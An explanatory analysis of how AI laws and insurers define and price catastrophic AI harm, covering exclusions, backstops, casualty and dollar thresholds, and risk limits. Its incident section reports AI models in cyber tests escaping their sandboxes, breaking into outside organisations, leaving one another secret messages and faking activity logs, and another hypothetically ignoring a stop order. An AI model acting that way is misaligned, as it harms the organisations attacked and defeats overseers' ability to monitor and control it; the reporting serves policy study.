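"Arising out of" is a looser link than the "materially contribute" test in the state AI laws. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know*, an insurance broker's warning to its clients, says that CG 40 47 may apply even when AI is only one of several causes. For example, a contractor might use a chatbot to plan a day's work, and the plan might put two crews under the same crane when a worn cable snaps. The insurer could argue that the second crew was there only because of the chatbot, while the contractor would blame the cable.

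The definition of generative AI is also open to argument. Verisk based it on definitions from government sources and insurance regulators, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. A system that writes essays clearly fits the definition, but a warehouse robot's vision system is harder to classify. It learns from data, and an insurer could call its decision to turn left a "response". The warehouse's lawyers would reply that the word "generative" must narrow the term, and that the insurer's reading would cover almost any AI system.

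*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) finds the definition workable for an exclusion, but points out that it does not distinguish systems that return an answer and wait from agents, which make plans and act on them, for example by moving money. In July 2026 Verisk confirmed that it was working on exclusions for agents.

CSIS argues that the word "alleged" in Berkley's wording could let a plaintiff's lawyer strip a defendant of its insurance just by mentioning AI in the complaint. That is possible, but plaintiffs usually want the defendant to be insured, because the insurer may be the only party able to pay. Many of their lawyers would have a good reason to leave AI out. The insurer would then have to look for evidence that AI was involved, mostly in records that its own customer controls.

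Fenwick notes that insurance coverage has usually depended on the type of legal claim. For example, a rejected job applicant's discrimination claim falls under employment insurance whether a manager or a program rejected the applicant. AI exclusions instead make coverage depend on whether AI was involved. If a company's policies have different exclusions, each may cover only part of a loss, or none of it.

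### Silent cover and its limits

Most policies don't mention AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) uses "silent AI" for risks that a policy neither expressly covers nor excludes. For example, a policy that covers professional mistakes in general may also cover mistakes an AI system makes. Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from this kind of silent coverage as of March 2026.

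The report comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), with co-authors from insurers, universities and AI developers. AIUC was founded to sell insurance, audits and certification for AI agents (Fortune, 2025), so it benefits if businesses come to distrust silent cover, meaning policies that don't state whether they cover AI. The report proposes that regulators make insurers state whether each policy covers AI, as Lloyd's did for cyber risks from 2020.

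| Type of cover | What it covers | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Silent cover in an ordinary policy | Whatever the general wording includes | The policy's usual limit, if the insurer or a court agrees that it applies |
| Armilla | Poor performance, false or inaccurate output, regulatory violations | $25 million |
| AIUC | Failures of AI agents that meet its safety standard | $50 million |
| Munich Re's aiSure | A model performing worse than agreed | Leung and colleagues describe it only as mid-market |

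Silent cover can be worth more than express cover, though it is less certain. If a company with a $200 million liability policy has a $120 million AI loss and an even chance of persuading a court that the policy applies, its silent cover is worth $60 million on average, before legal costs. AIUC's largest policy would pay $50 million. But the company can't rely on the silent cover when it budgets, and it may wait years for the court's decision.

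The uncertainty is also bad for insurers, who may owe money for a risk they never charged for. CSIS quotes the reinsurance broker Lockton Re, which wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". Lockton Re earns money by arranging cover, so it too has a commercial interest in persuading insurers to deal with the problem.

Policies that expressly cover AI also have gaps. Trout and colleagues report that some insurers exclude large outages at the companies that supply AI models. AXA XL's generative AI cover is only for businesses that develop or deploy their own models, not for users of services such as ChatGPT. The supplier may not pay much either. For example, OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a business that pays OpenAI $2 million a year lost $80 million because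 of a faulty model, it might recover only $2 million from OpenAI, and it would bear the other $78 million itself if its AI policy excluded failures at suppliers.

AI developers also have trouble buying enough cover. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025. Anthropic is using its own funds to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

None of these exclusions or AI policies depends on a number of deaths or uses a figure near $1 billion. The closest match is the $1 billion starting point of Beazley's cyber catastrophe bond, which applies whether or not AI was involved. California's AI law imposes duties once the possible damage is large enough, whereas a $50 million limit in an AI policy caps what the insurer pays. If a company with that limit caused a $1 billion disaster, it or its victims would have to bear the remaining $950 million.

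### How insurers model a large AI loss

The main difficulty for insurers is accumulation, where one event causes many claims at once. If an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with an independent 1% chance of a $1 million AI loss in any year, it can expect about 100 claims a year, costing $100 million, and will almost never see more than 150. If all the customers instead rely on the same model, which has a 1% chance each year of failing for everyone at once, the average cost is still $100 million a year. But the insurer then owes $10 billion in one year out of 100 and nothing in the rest.

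Real customers fall somewhere between these two cases. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80% of the market for business access to AI models, but that most developers of AI applications keep a backup from another supplier, which would limit the damage from an outage. A backup wouldn't help with a court ruling that made every business using AI liable for a new kind of harm. Leung and colleagues found no product that covers losses that hit many insurers' customers at once.

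CyberCube, which sells risk models to insurers, has sorted possible AI losses into six "event families". Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, in *AI Catastrophe Risk*, describe them as follows:

1. **Media, regulatory and protected information:** the way a model was built or used breaks the law, for example through copyright infringement.
2. **Output generation failure:** a model gives a person bad information, and the person acts on it.
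3. **Automated decision failure:** a system makes a harmful decision itself, such as wrongly refusing an insurance claim.
4. **Physical perils:** a bad decision injures people or damages property. This family includes dangerous biological designs.
5. **Adversarial exploitation:** criminals use AI to deceive people or attack computers.
6. **Supply chain and dependency failure:** a widely used model breaks, becomes corrupted or disappears.

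To use the method, an insurer compares each family with 11 kinds of insurance, from cyber to car liability, and marks each of the 66 combinations as covered, silent or excluded. The results show which policies the insurer might have to pay out on, but not how much, because CyberCube attaches no probabilities or loss estimates to the families.

Several of the families have little to do with the dangers that state AI laws cover. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which belongs in the first family, exceeds California's $1 billion threshold, but copyright infringement isn't one of California's pathways. In the sixth family, Laux and colleagues include the US government's forced withdrawal of an Anthropic model in June 2026. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could likewise cause losses at thousands of businesses that depend on the suspended model. Whether their insurers had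 to pay would depend on how each policy treated government orders.

Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, published a paper with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Testudo in March 2026. According to *Gallagher Re report warns traditional insurance is failing to cover AI-related liabilities* (Mixides, 2026), the paper warns that faults in widely used AI models could lead to claims in many industries at once, unlike a traditional catastrophe. Testudo sells AI insurance, and Gallagher Re would earn money from arranging reinsurance for it.

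Testudo also reports that the cumulative number of US lawsuits involving generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. There were very few such cases in 2021, since ChatGPT didn't come out until late 2022. The figure helps estimate how often businesses will face ordinary claims, but it is little help in estimating the size of a rare disaster.

In October 2025, the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, tested generative AI against nine standard criteria for whether a risk is insurable. CSIS reports that AI failed three of them outright. Two were the maximum possible loss and the insurer's knowledge of the customer. CSIS gives the third as the average size of a loss in one place and the frequency of losses in another. Either would be hard to estimate. The cases CSIS lists range from 812 Canadian dollars, for a refund that Air Canada's chatbot invented, to Anthropic's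 $1.5 billion settlement.

The largest figure comes from Trout and colleagues, who describe an AI disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage. They think it could reduce US economic output by several trillion dollars over five years, because insurers would withdraw cover, businesses would stop adopting AI and investors would sell. Rosanes notes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that this is a scenario, not a forecast, and that some people in the industry think AIUC's warnings are overstated.

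The report's own comparison with the attacks of September 11, 2001, gives a smaller multiple. In 2026 dollars, it puts the direct loss of life and property at $56 billion and the total cost, including lost output, at about $150 billion, or 2.7 times the direct loss. If "several trillion" means three trillion, the AI scenario assumes a multiple of 30. The federal government stepped in after 2001, and the economy now depends heavily on AI investment. Both are reasons to expect a higher multiple in the AI scenario, but they don't justify a multiple of 30.

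According to the same paper, a proper model would need a definition of the event, the probable maximum loss, and the loss to expect once in 100 or 250 years. The Federal Insurance Office already asks terrorism insurers each year to estimate their losses from one imaginary attack. As an easy first step, the paper suggests that the office could choose an attack that uses AI. Insurers would then have to estimate their losses from an AI disaster before one happened.

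### Paying for a measured event

A parametric contract avoids some of these difficulties by paying a set sum when a measured event occurs. For example, an insurer could promise $5 million if a named AI model were unavailable for more than 12 hours. The customer wouldn't have to prove how much it had lost, and nobody would need to decide whether the loss "arose out of" AI. The insurer would also know in advance the most it could owe, which would be $10 billion if it sold 2,000 such contracts on the same model.

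The payment under a parametric contract may not match the loss. A hospital that lost $20 million in an 11-hour outage would get nothing, while a business that barely used the model would collect $5 million after a 13-hour outage. These contracts also suit outages better than errors, because the length of an outage is easy to measure, but somebody has to judge whether a model's medical advice was wrong.

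Under Munich Re's aiSure, the insurer and the customer agree on a target, such as a maximum error rate, and the cover applies if the model misses it. This works when a model does one task with answers that someone can check. Setting a target would be much harder for an agent that answers emails, writes software and pays bills.

### Who would pay above the private limits

Trout and colleagues use "catastrophic" for losses of roughly hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so a disaster at California's $1 billion threshold would count. But they think private insurers could cope with losses up to the low tens of billions. Above that, they expect governments to provide most of the money.

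CSIS proposes a federal backstop with three layers, like the scheme for nuclear accidents. Private insurers would pay first, then a fund that the AI industry pays into, and finally the government. Congress would have to decide in advance what kind of model failure counts, how large the total loss must be to trigger the scheme, and which official certifies the event. CSIS doesn't propose a figure for the total loss.

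It does attribute figures to Trout and colleagues, of roughly $500 million for the first layer and the low tens of billions for the second. In their text, however, the $500 million is the first layer of the nuclear scheme, whose industry layer is about $13 billion, and they label the proportions in their diagram for AI as illustrative. The figures can still show how the layers would work. With a $20 billion industry fund, they would divide losses like this:

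| Total insured loss | Private insurers | AI industry fund | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million | Nothing |
| $30 billion | $500 million | $20 billion | $9.5 billion |

Trout and colleagues prefer to make the industry's layer of coverage a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The leading AI developers would insure one another, pay for safety research and inspect each other's practices. Catastrophe bonds could add some money, and the government would cover the largest losses. The paper doesn't give a dollar figure at which the government would start to pay.

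The main objection to a backstop is that companies take less care when someone else will pay for their mistakes, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose a $150 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $30 billion disaster from 2% to 1%, reducing expected losses by $300 million. If private insurers and the industry fund had to pay the first $20.5 billion, the safeguard would cut their expected losses by $205 million, more than it costs. If the government paid everything above $500 million, it would cut their expected losses by only $5 million, and they would have no financial reason to buy it.

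Even with the larger fund, a developer might not pay for the safeguard alone, because most of the savings would go to its rivals. The mutual would therefore need rules requiring each member to protect the others.

Supporters reply that the government would probably have to rescue victims and important companies anyway after a very large disaster. Trout and colleagues argue that if the government promises in advance to pay, it can demand premiums and better security in return. This is a good argument for a backstop only if the government sets such conditions.

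Two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, argued in May 2026 that fears about whether AI is insurable will prove "exaggerated or unwarranted". They note that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialist market to develop as it did for cyber risks. CSIS answers that if they are right, its proposed government backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. But even a backstop that never pays out would create moral hazard, and so harm the public, if developers took bigger risks because they expected the government to cover the worst losses.

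CSIS also has an interest here. Its report recommends that governments license independent verification organisations, an idea developed by Fathom, the nonprofit that paid for the report.

A layered scheme also relies on private insurers to reward careful companies. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers will price AI cover in ways that make developers safer. According to a reply published by LawAI, insurers have considerable room to reduce harm, but Schwarcz and Wolff are right that many things would have to go well. Nuclear insurers have varied their premiums by up to about 40% depending on what their engineers found at a plant, according to Trout and colleagues. Cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for good security, but Schwarcz and Wolff found that they mostly competed on price and breadth of cover, and often didn't enforce their own security requirements.

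## Where do the figures come from, and are they consistent?

An insurer can choose an attachment point based on its past claims and the largest loss it could survive. Legislators had no comparable record of AI disasters when they settled on 50 people and $1 billion. California's figures changed several times in 2024 and 2025, and no reason for the final ones appears in the committee analyses of SB 53 or in the committee's last hearing on it.

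### From "mass casualties" to 50 people

The figures start with SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing, describes an early draft that explicitly counted casualties only if they came from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. For a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or a crime by a model acting on its own, the draft required at least $500 million in damage. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals and killed 80 patients could have fallen short of that threshold if it caused less than $500 million in damage, although the draft also had a catch-all for comparably severe threats. By June, legislators had added "mass casualties" to both categories, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

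The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) never defined "mass casualties," even in the version that both houses passed in August. Emergency doctors call an event a mass casualty incident if it overwhelms local hospitals, which a bus crash can do in a rural county. A federal law on helping local police defines "mass killings" as three or more killings in one incident. A court might instead have inferred from the $500 million figure next to the phrase that it meant dozens of deaths. Legislators replaced the phrase with a number in 2025, which at least removed that uncertainty.

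| Date | Text | People killed or hurt | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | SB 1047, early draft | "Mass casualties", for weapons only | At least $500 million, for cyberattacks and autonomous crime |
| August 2024 | SB 1047, final text | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million, except for weapons |
| June 2025 | New York's RAISE Act, first text | 100 or more | At least $1 billion |
| July 2025 | SB 53, draft | More than 100 | More than $1 billion |
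| September 2025 | SB 53, final text | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| March 2026 | RAISE Act, amended text | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |

The Future of Life Institute, which supported SB 1047, called $500 million "remarkably high" and extremely hard to assess in early testing. It asked legislators to remove the figure from the cyberattack and crime categories. They kept it, then doubled it in the next bill. The institute's point about testing still seems right, and companies rely on capability thresholds for much the same reason.

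Between July and September 2025, California's legislators widened the definition by halving the casualty figure, but narrowed it by no longer counting a "scheme, or course of conduct" as a whole. It is therefore hard to say whether the definition became wider or narrower overall. A single attack that killed 60 people would not have met the July threshold but would meet the final one. Six linked attacks that killed 20 people each would have met the July threshold, with 120 deaths in total, but would not meet the final one if each attack is a separate incident.

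### Why 50?

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection came closest to giving a reason in its July 2025 analysis, when the figure was still 100. It wrote that the high threshold meant "only the most dire situations are captured". That reason supports a high number, but it would support 30 or 1,000 as well as 100.

In its September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the main changes since July but left out the drop in the casualty figure from 100 to 50. This may be because the committee was listing ways legislators had narrowed the bill to satisfy opponents, and a lower casualty figure widens it. The committee justified the definition by marginal risk, which can help decide what kinds of harm to include, such as bioweapons, but not how many deaths to require.

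Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, went through the amendments at the September 11 hearing without mentioning the casualty figure, and nobody asked him why the threshold was 50, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). When the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked what the worst scenario was, Wiener mentioned weapons, attacks on the banking system and the electric grid, and large cybercrimes. He also brought up models that encourage children to kill themselves. He called this "catastrophic for that family" but conceded that such a death might not meet the bill's definitions.

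Opponents focused on other issues. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association complained that the bill was "untethered to measurable standards" and that its reporting duties were vague, according to Stateline's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws*. In the passages of his veto message that the committee reproduces, Newsom criticises SB 1047 for regulating models by size and cost, and doesn't discuss its harm thresholds.

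Bargaining most likely explains why SB 53's casualty figure was lowered to 50. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told the committee that the last amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties. Legislators may have accepted the lower figure in return for the single-incident rule and the new exclusions, though nobody at the hearing described such a trade. Other drafters then copied the figure, which is now in the New York and Illinois laws, the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft bill and OpenAI's compliance framework.

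OpenAI's much higher figures may have been inherited too, because Anthropic's first safety policy had already used the same ones.

### Do the deaths and the dollars match?

One way to compare the two parts of a threshold is to convert deaths into money. US agencies do this with the "value of a statistical life" when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The Department of Transportation currently uses a value of $14.2 million, up from $13.7 million for 2024.

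| Threshold | Lowest number of deaths that meets it | Value of those deaths | Money threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 51 | $724 million | More than $1 billion |
| First RAISE text and Illinois SB 3444 | 100 | $1.42 billion | At least $1 billion |
| xAI's policy | 101 | $1.43 billion | More than $1 billion |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | 2,000 | $28.4 billion | $200 billion |

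California's two figures are fairly consistent with each other. They would match at about 70 deaths, so 50 is somewhat too low, and the earlier 100 was too high by a similar proportion. No one explained either figure, so this consistency could easily be luck.

OpenAI's thresholds for deaths and economic damage differ by a factor of about seven when deaths are converted to dollars, and no natural reading of the wording makes them equal. Even 9,999 deaths, the most that "thousands" could naturally mean, would be worth $142 billion, less than the $200 billion that "hundreds of billions" implies at minimum. OpenAI therefore treats 2,000 deaths as severe harm, but not $150 billion of damage in which nobody is hurt.

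Some gap in that direction is reasonable. People can rebuild a factory, and insurance may pay for it. OpenAI also counts all economic damage, including lost sales, and a short disruption can cause huge losses in sales while doing little lasting harm. But these reasons don't justify a factor of seven, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it chose either figure.

### When an injury counts as a death

Including injuries changes the comparison considerably. California counts a serious injury the same as a death, while the Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* values each level of injury at a fraction of the value of a life. A "serious" injury, such as a broken thigh bone, counts for 10.5%, a "severe" one for 26.6% and a "critical" one for 59.3%.

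| What happens to 51 people | Value at $14.2 million a life |
|---|---|
| All die | $724 million |
| All have critical injuries | $429 million |
| All have severe injuries | $193 million |
| All have serious injuries | $76 million |

Each of these rows could meet California's casualty threshold, depending on how a court reads "serious injury". The law requires 51 serious injuries, but at the Department's weight for a serious injury, about 670 would equal $1 billion of property damage.

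Treating deaths and injuries equally has a practical advantage when a developer has to judge the risk in advance. Whether the victim of a nerve agent dies may depend on how far away the nearest hospital is, so forecasting deaths and injuries separately would add detail but not much accuracy. Equal weighting is harder to defend in a liability shield such as SB 3444, because a court would know who had died and who had recovered.

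Casualties and property damage also count separately under the law. Suppose an attack kills 40 people, injures nobody else and destroys $900 million of property. The total harm is about $1.47 billion by the Department's method, yet the attack meets neither part of California's threshold. An attack that broke 51 people's legs and damaged nothing would meet it with about one-twentieth of the harm. Drafters could fix this by adding the percentage of the casualty figure that an attack reaches to the percentage of the dollar figure, and counting attacks that total more than 100%. The first attack would then count, because it reaches 80% of the casualty figure and 90% of the dollar figure, for a total of 170%.

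None of these conversions is precise. The value of a statistical life comes from people's choices about small, everyday risks, such as how much extra pay they want for a dangerous job. It isn't the price of a particular person's life, and it may not suit a disaster that kills 50 people at once, which many people would think worse than 50 separate accidents. It also leaves out later effects such as fear, closed businesses and new laws. Money stolen from a bank raises a different problem. Economists usually treat it as a transfer rather than a loss to society, because the thief gains what the bank loses. The method can show that OpenAI's figures are far apart, but it is too imprecise to show that California should have chosen 70 instead of 50.

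### What inflation does to $1 billion

SB 1047 would have raised its $500 million threshold every year in line with California's consumer prices, starting in 2026. *SB 53* uses a fixed $1 billion, as do New York and Illinois. If prices rise by 3% a year, $1 billion will buy in ten years what $744 million buys today, and legislators would have to raise the threshold to $1.34 billion to keep its real value the same.

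Indexing to inflation is common, so its absence is a little surprising. For example, a 1995 federal law requires agencies to analyse rules that could cost state, local and tribal governments or private businesses $100 million or more in a year, and that threshold rises with inflation (Department of Transportation, *Economic Values Used in Analyses*, 2025). But a fixed figure is easier to remember and to copy into another state's law. The error from ignoring inflation is also small compared with the uncertainty in any forecast of AI damage, at least for the first few years.

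Inflation slowly widens the definition for property damage, but not for casualties. This adds to developers' duties in California, but would add to their protection under SB 3444.

The Department's value of a life rises with incomes as well as prices. It went from $9.1 million in 2012 to $14.2 million in 2025, or about 3.5% a year. At that rate it would reach about $20 million in 2035, which would value 51 deaths at $1.02 billion. The two parts of California's threshold would then, by coincidence, be almost equal.

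### How likely is too likely?

The figures for deaths and damage cover the severity of a risk but not its probability. The state laws give no figure for probability, although regulators of some older industries do.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, has a figure for an accident of almost the same size. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) classes the risk of a single accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE took this figure from a study of Canvey Island, on the Thames, where people lived close to oil and gas installations. HSE intended it for major industrial sites and warned that it might not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam.

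A risk below the limit isn't automatically acceptable. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues describe the usual three regions of risk: unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. In the tolerable region, a company must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which in Britain means that further precautions would cost grossly more than they were worth. A plant with a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of killing 50 people would probably be in this region.

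HSE's limit applies whatever the benefits, except in extraordinary circumstances, whereas the FRONTIER Act's test weighs catastrophic risk against benefits. If the risk of an accident that killed 50 people were exactly at HSE's limit, such accidents would cause an average of 0.01 deaths a year, valued at $142,000 by the American method. Almost any profitable factory brings larger benefits than that, so a test that only weighed costs and benefits would allow a much more dangerous plant.

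In practice, HSE has applied the limit less strictly than this suggests. According to its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites with major accident hazards, HSE's policy was not to enforce risk reduction where the only concern was the number of people who might die in a single accident. HSE expected companies to adopt cheap or reasonably priced measures voluntarily, and thought larger improvements might come when old plants needed replacing.

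A limit for AI would also need a unit, such as a single company or the whole industry. If ten developers each ran a 1-in-5,000 yearly risk, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 1 in 500 a year. Aviation shows how much the unit matters. Under American guidance for large aircraft, a failure that would cause a crash should have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, or less. At one in a billion, an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year would have a yearly risk of about 1 in 330,000 from that failure, but a fleet of 10,000 such aircraft would have a yearly risk of about 3%. For AI, a limit for the whole industry may make more sense than one for each company, because a widely used model could contribute to a disaster almost anywhere, while a factory mostly endangers its neighbours.

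The main obstacle to using a numerical risk limit is measuring the risk. Engineers can estimate how often a chemical plant's valves fail because thousands of valves have failed before, but no frontier model has a comparable record of mass-casualty accidents. If a developer's estimate runs from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 a year, the developer can't tell whether it meets a limit of 1 in 5,000.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argue that a limit on risk is more principled than one on capability, but harder to check reliably. They therefore recommend that companies choose a tolerable level of risk, use it to help set their capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds for decisions about particular models.

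Suppose a company adopts HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year and expects ten people a year to try to use its model for an attack that could kill 50 or more. Each attempt can then have at most a 1-in-50,000 chance of success. If tests and expert estimates suggest that the model's help would raise that chance to 1 in 10,000, the yearly risk would be 1 in 1,000, five times the limit. Safeguards that stopped 80% of the attempts would bring it back to 1 in 5,000. The result depends on the guess that ten people will try, but the company has written that guess down, so outsiders can challenge it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) likewise proposes that companies turn a stated risk tolerance into measurable limits on abilities and matching requirements for safeguards.

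Koessler and her co-authors think regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to set the tolerable level of risk, because the public bears it. California, New York and Illinois have set the number of casualties but left developers to decide what probability is acceptable. Two companies assessing the risk of an attack that kills 51 people could therefore set different limits, one accepting a yearly chance of 1 in 100 and the other no more than 1 in 100,000, and neither would contradict a figure in the law.

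## Which real and hypothetical events would meet the definitions?

The same event can be a catastrophe under one definition and not under another. The five cases below are a group of real break-ins by AI models in 2026, a real computer outage reimagined as an AI agent's mistake, and three invented events.

In the state laws, "catastrophic risk" refers to harm that could happen in the future, so an event meets the definition here if a developer that had foreseen it would have had to treat it as a catastrophic risk. A separate definition determines whether the developer must report the event afterwards. For insurance, we assume a reinsurance contract that pays up to $200 million per event for losses above $100 million, the attachment point. We also assume that the company the victims sue has a liability policy with CG 40 47, the standard exclusion for injury and damage arising from generative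 AI.

### Break-ins during security tests

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible. The company had been testing how well several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype, could carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced their usual refusals for the test. The models left their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the test's answers. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), a background paper for an August hearing, quotes a Politico report of 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13.

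The known harm was small. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models, according to the cybersecurity news site The Record. The company was still checking then whether the intrusion had affected customers' data. OpenAI later said the models had also used four accounts on four other services. Neither company reported any injuries.

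OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, the first in April. In the most serious case, a model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model's code ran on 15 outside computers. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions. The UK AI Security Institute later reported unauthorised actions by a Claude model in its own testing. The San Francisco news site Mission Local describes incidents involving Meta's models, and one in May involving a German website that OpenAI's agents had hijacked.

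No SB 53 report is publicly known for any of these incidents. Jonathan Snow, a state emergency services official, told the August hearing that OpenAI's break-in fell short of the law's reporting threshold, according to Mission Local. If the break-in had qualified, the report would have been due no later than August 5, because OpenAI knew about it by July 21. Reports are confidential, so a company could have filed one voluntarily without the public knowing. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities.

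Three of the four reporting categories require harm that didn't happen. Gluck lists "loss of property" as enough for the loss-of-control category, and the stolen data might have counted as that, but the phrase doesn't appear in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill. Only the remaining category, for models that deceive their developer, could apply, but the committee's background paper for the August hearing omits it from its summary of what companies must report.

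In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) divide the deception category into three requirements and find each uncertain.

1. **The models deceived their developer.** When the article came out in July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. An investigation by METR and Redwood Research, published in late August, found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. That makes deception much easier to show, and Snow gave his view before it came out.
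2. **It happened outside a test designed to provoke this behaviour.** KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not to provoke deception or an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the statute better, since "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer.
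3. **It showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest requirement to meet, because the break-in did little damage and injured nobody. A regulator could reply that OpenAI itself called the incident "unprecedented" and took it as evidence that its models' test results carry over to real systems.

The incident was probably not reportable, mainly because of the third requirement, but it came closer than Snow's statement suggests. Anthropic's incidents were further from being reportable. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left a connection open. The company found no sign that the models were pursuing goals of their own. One model kept attacking after recognising that its target was real, while the newest of the three stopped. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed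 poor operational security as well as motivated reasoning and recklessness, neither of which amounts to deceiving the developer.

Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the OpenAI incident. He may be right, but that bill also required an incident to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument against reporting.

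The FRONTIER Act would make reporting much simpler, because a loss of control would have to be reported even if it caused no harm. OpenAI's incident would almost certainly count. Anthropic's three incidents are less clear because people had left the connection open, although the trade publication CFO Dive describes the models as having "escaped". Anthropic identified all three on July 24, so a 72-hour deadline starting then would have expired on July 27, the day it notified its testing partner and began contacting the affected organisations.

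The break-ins don't clearly fit the EU AI Act's list of serious incidents unless they breached fundamental-rights obligations, for example by exposing personal data. Companies that signed the code of practice must also report serious cybersecurity breaches, but lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to models that escape during a test. The harm was far below the thresholds in SB 3444 and OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and no known insurance claims approach the reinsurance attachment point. The CG 40 47 exclusion would probably make no difference, because standard liability policies don't treat electronic data as tangible property and so would provide little cover even without it.

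Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reported on November 16 that the state's attorney general had sued the company on other grounds, alleging that it misled the public about how unsafe its products are and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The suit doesn't depend on whether the break-in was reportable. Winning it also wouldn't show that the break-in was a catastrophic risk, because a company could foresee a theft of test answers without foreseeing harm to more than 50 people.

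### The CrowdStrike outage, with an AI agent at fault

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand. Parametrix, a company that models and insures cloud outages, estimated that the Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. It expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of that, or $540 million to $1.08 billion. CyberCube estimated insured losses worldwide at $400 million to $1.5 billion.

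Suppose an AI agent built on a frontier model had written and sent out the update without anyone checking its work. The agent had permission to do this but made a mistake.

It isn't clear that such an outage would pass California's $1 billion threshold. Delta Air Lines reported about $380 million in lost revenue and $170 million in extra expenses. The lost revenue may not count, because an airline doesn't own ticket sales it never made. Repair costs are more likely to count, because a computer that won't start is arguably damaged. Repairing 8.5 million computers would pass $1 billion if the average repair cost more than about $118. An hour of a technician's time could cost that much, though many repairs took less than an hour.

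The pathway matters more, because it would exclude the outage even if repairs had cost $50 billion. The agent didn't help anyone make a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or commit one of the listed crimes. It also stayed within its permissions, so it didn't evade anyone's control. If it had ignored an order to stop, or got round a rule requiring it to test each update on a few computers first, the third pathway might apply, even though the damage would be the same.

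The FRONTIER Act's pathways would exclude the outage too, and the agent's mistake probably wouldn't count as a loss of control. SB 3444 covers only certain kinds of disaster, which probably don't include one caused by an unintentional mistake. OpenAI's definition counts lost sales and has no list of pathways, but the $5.4 billion loss is less than 3% of the $200 billion minimum that its wording implies.

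Under EU law, a disruption of critical infrastructure must be serious and irreversible, and most airlines and hospitals recovered from the outage within days. However, serious harm to one patient whose operation was postponed would be enough to meet the definition, even if the outage caused it only indirectly. Such a case is quite possible because so many hospitals were involved, but it would be hard to prove.

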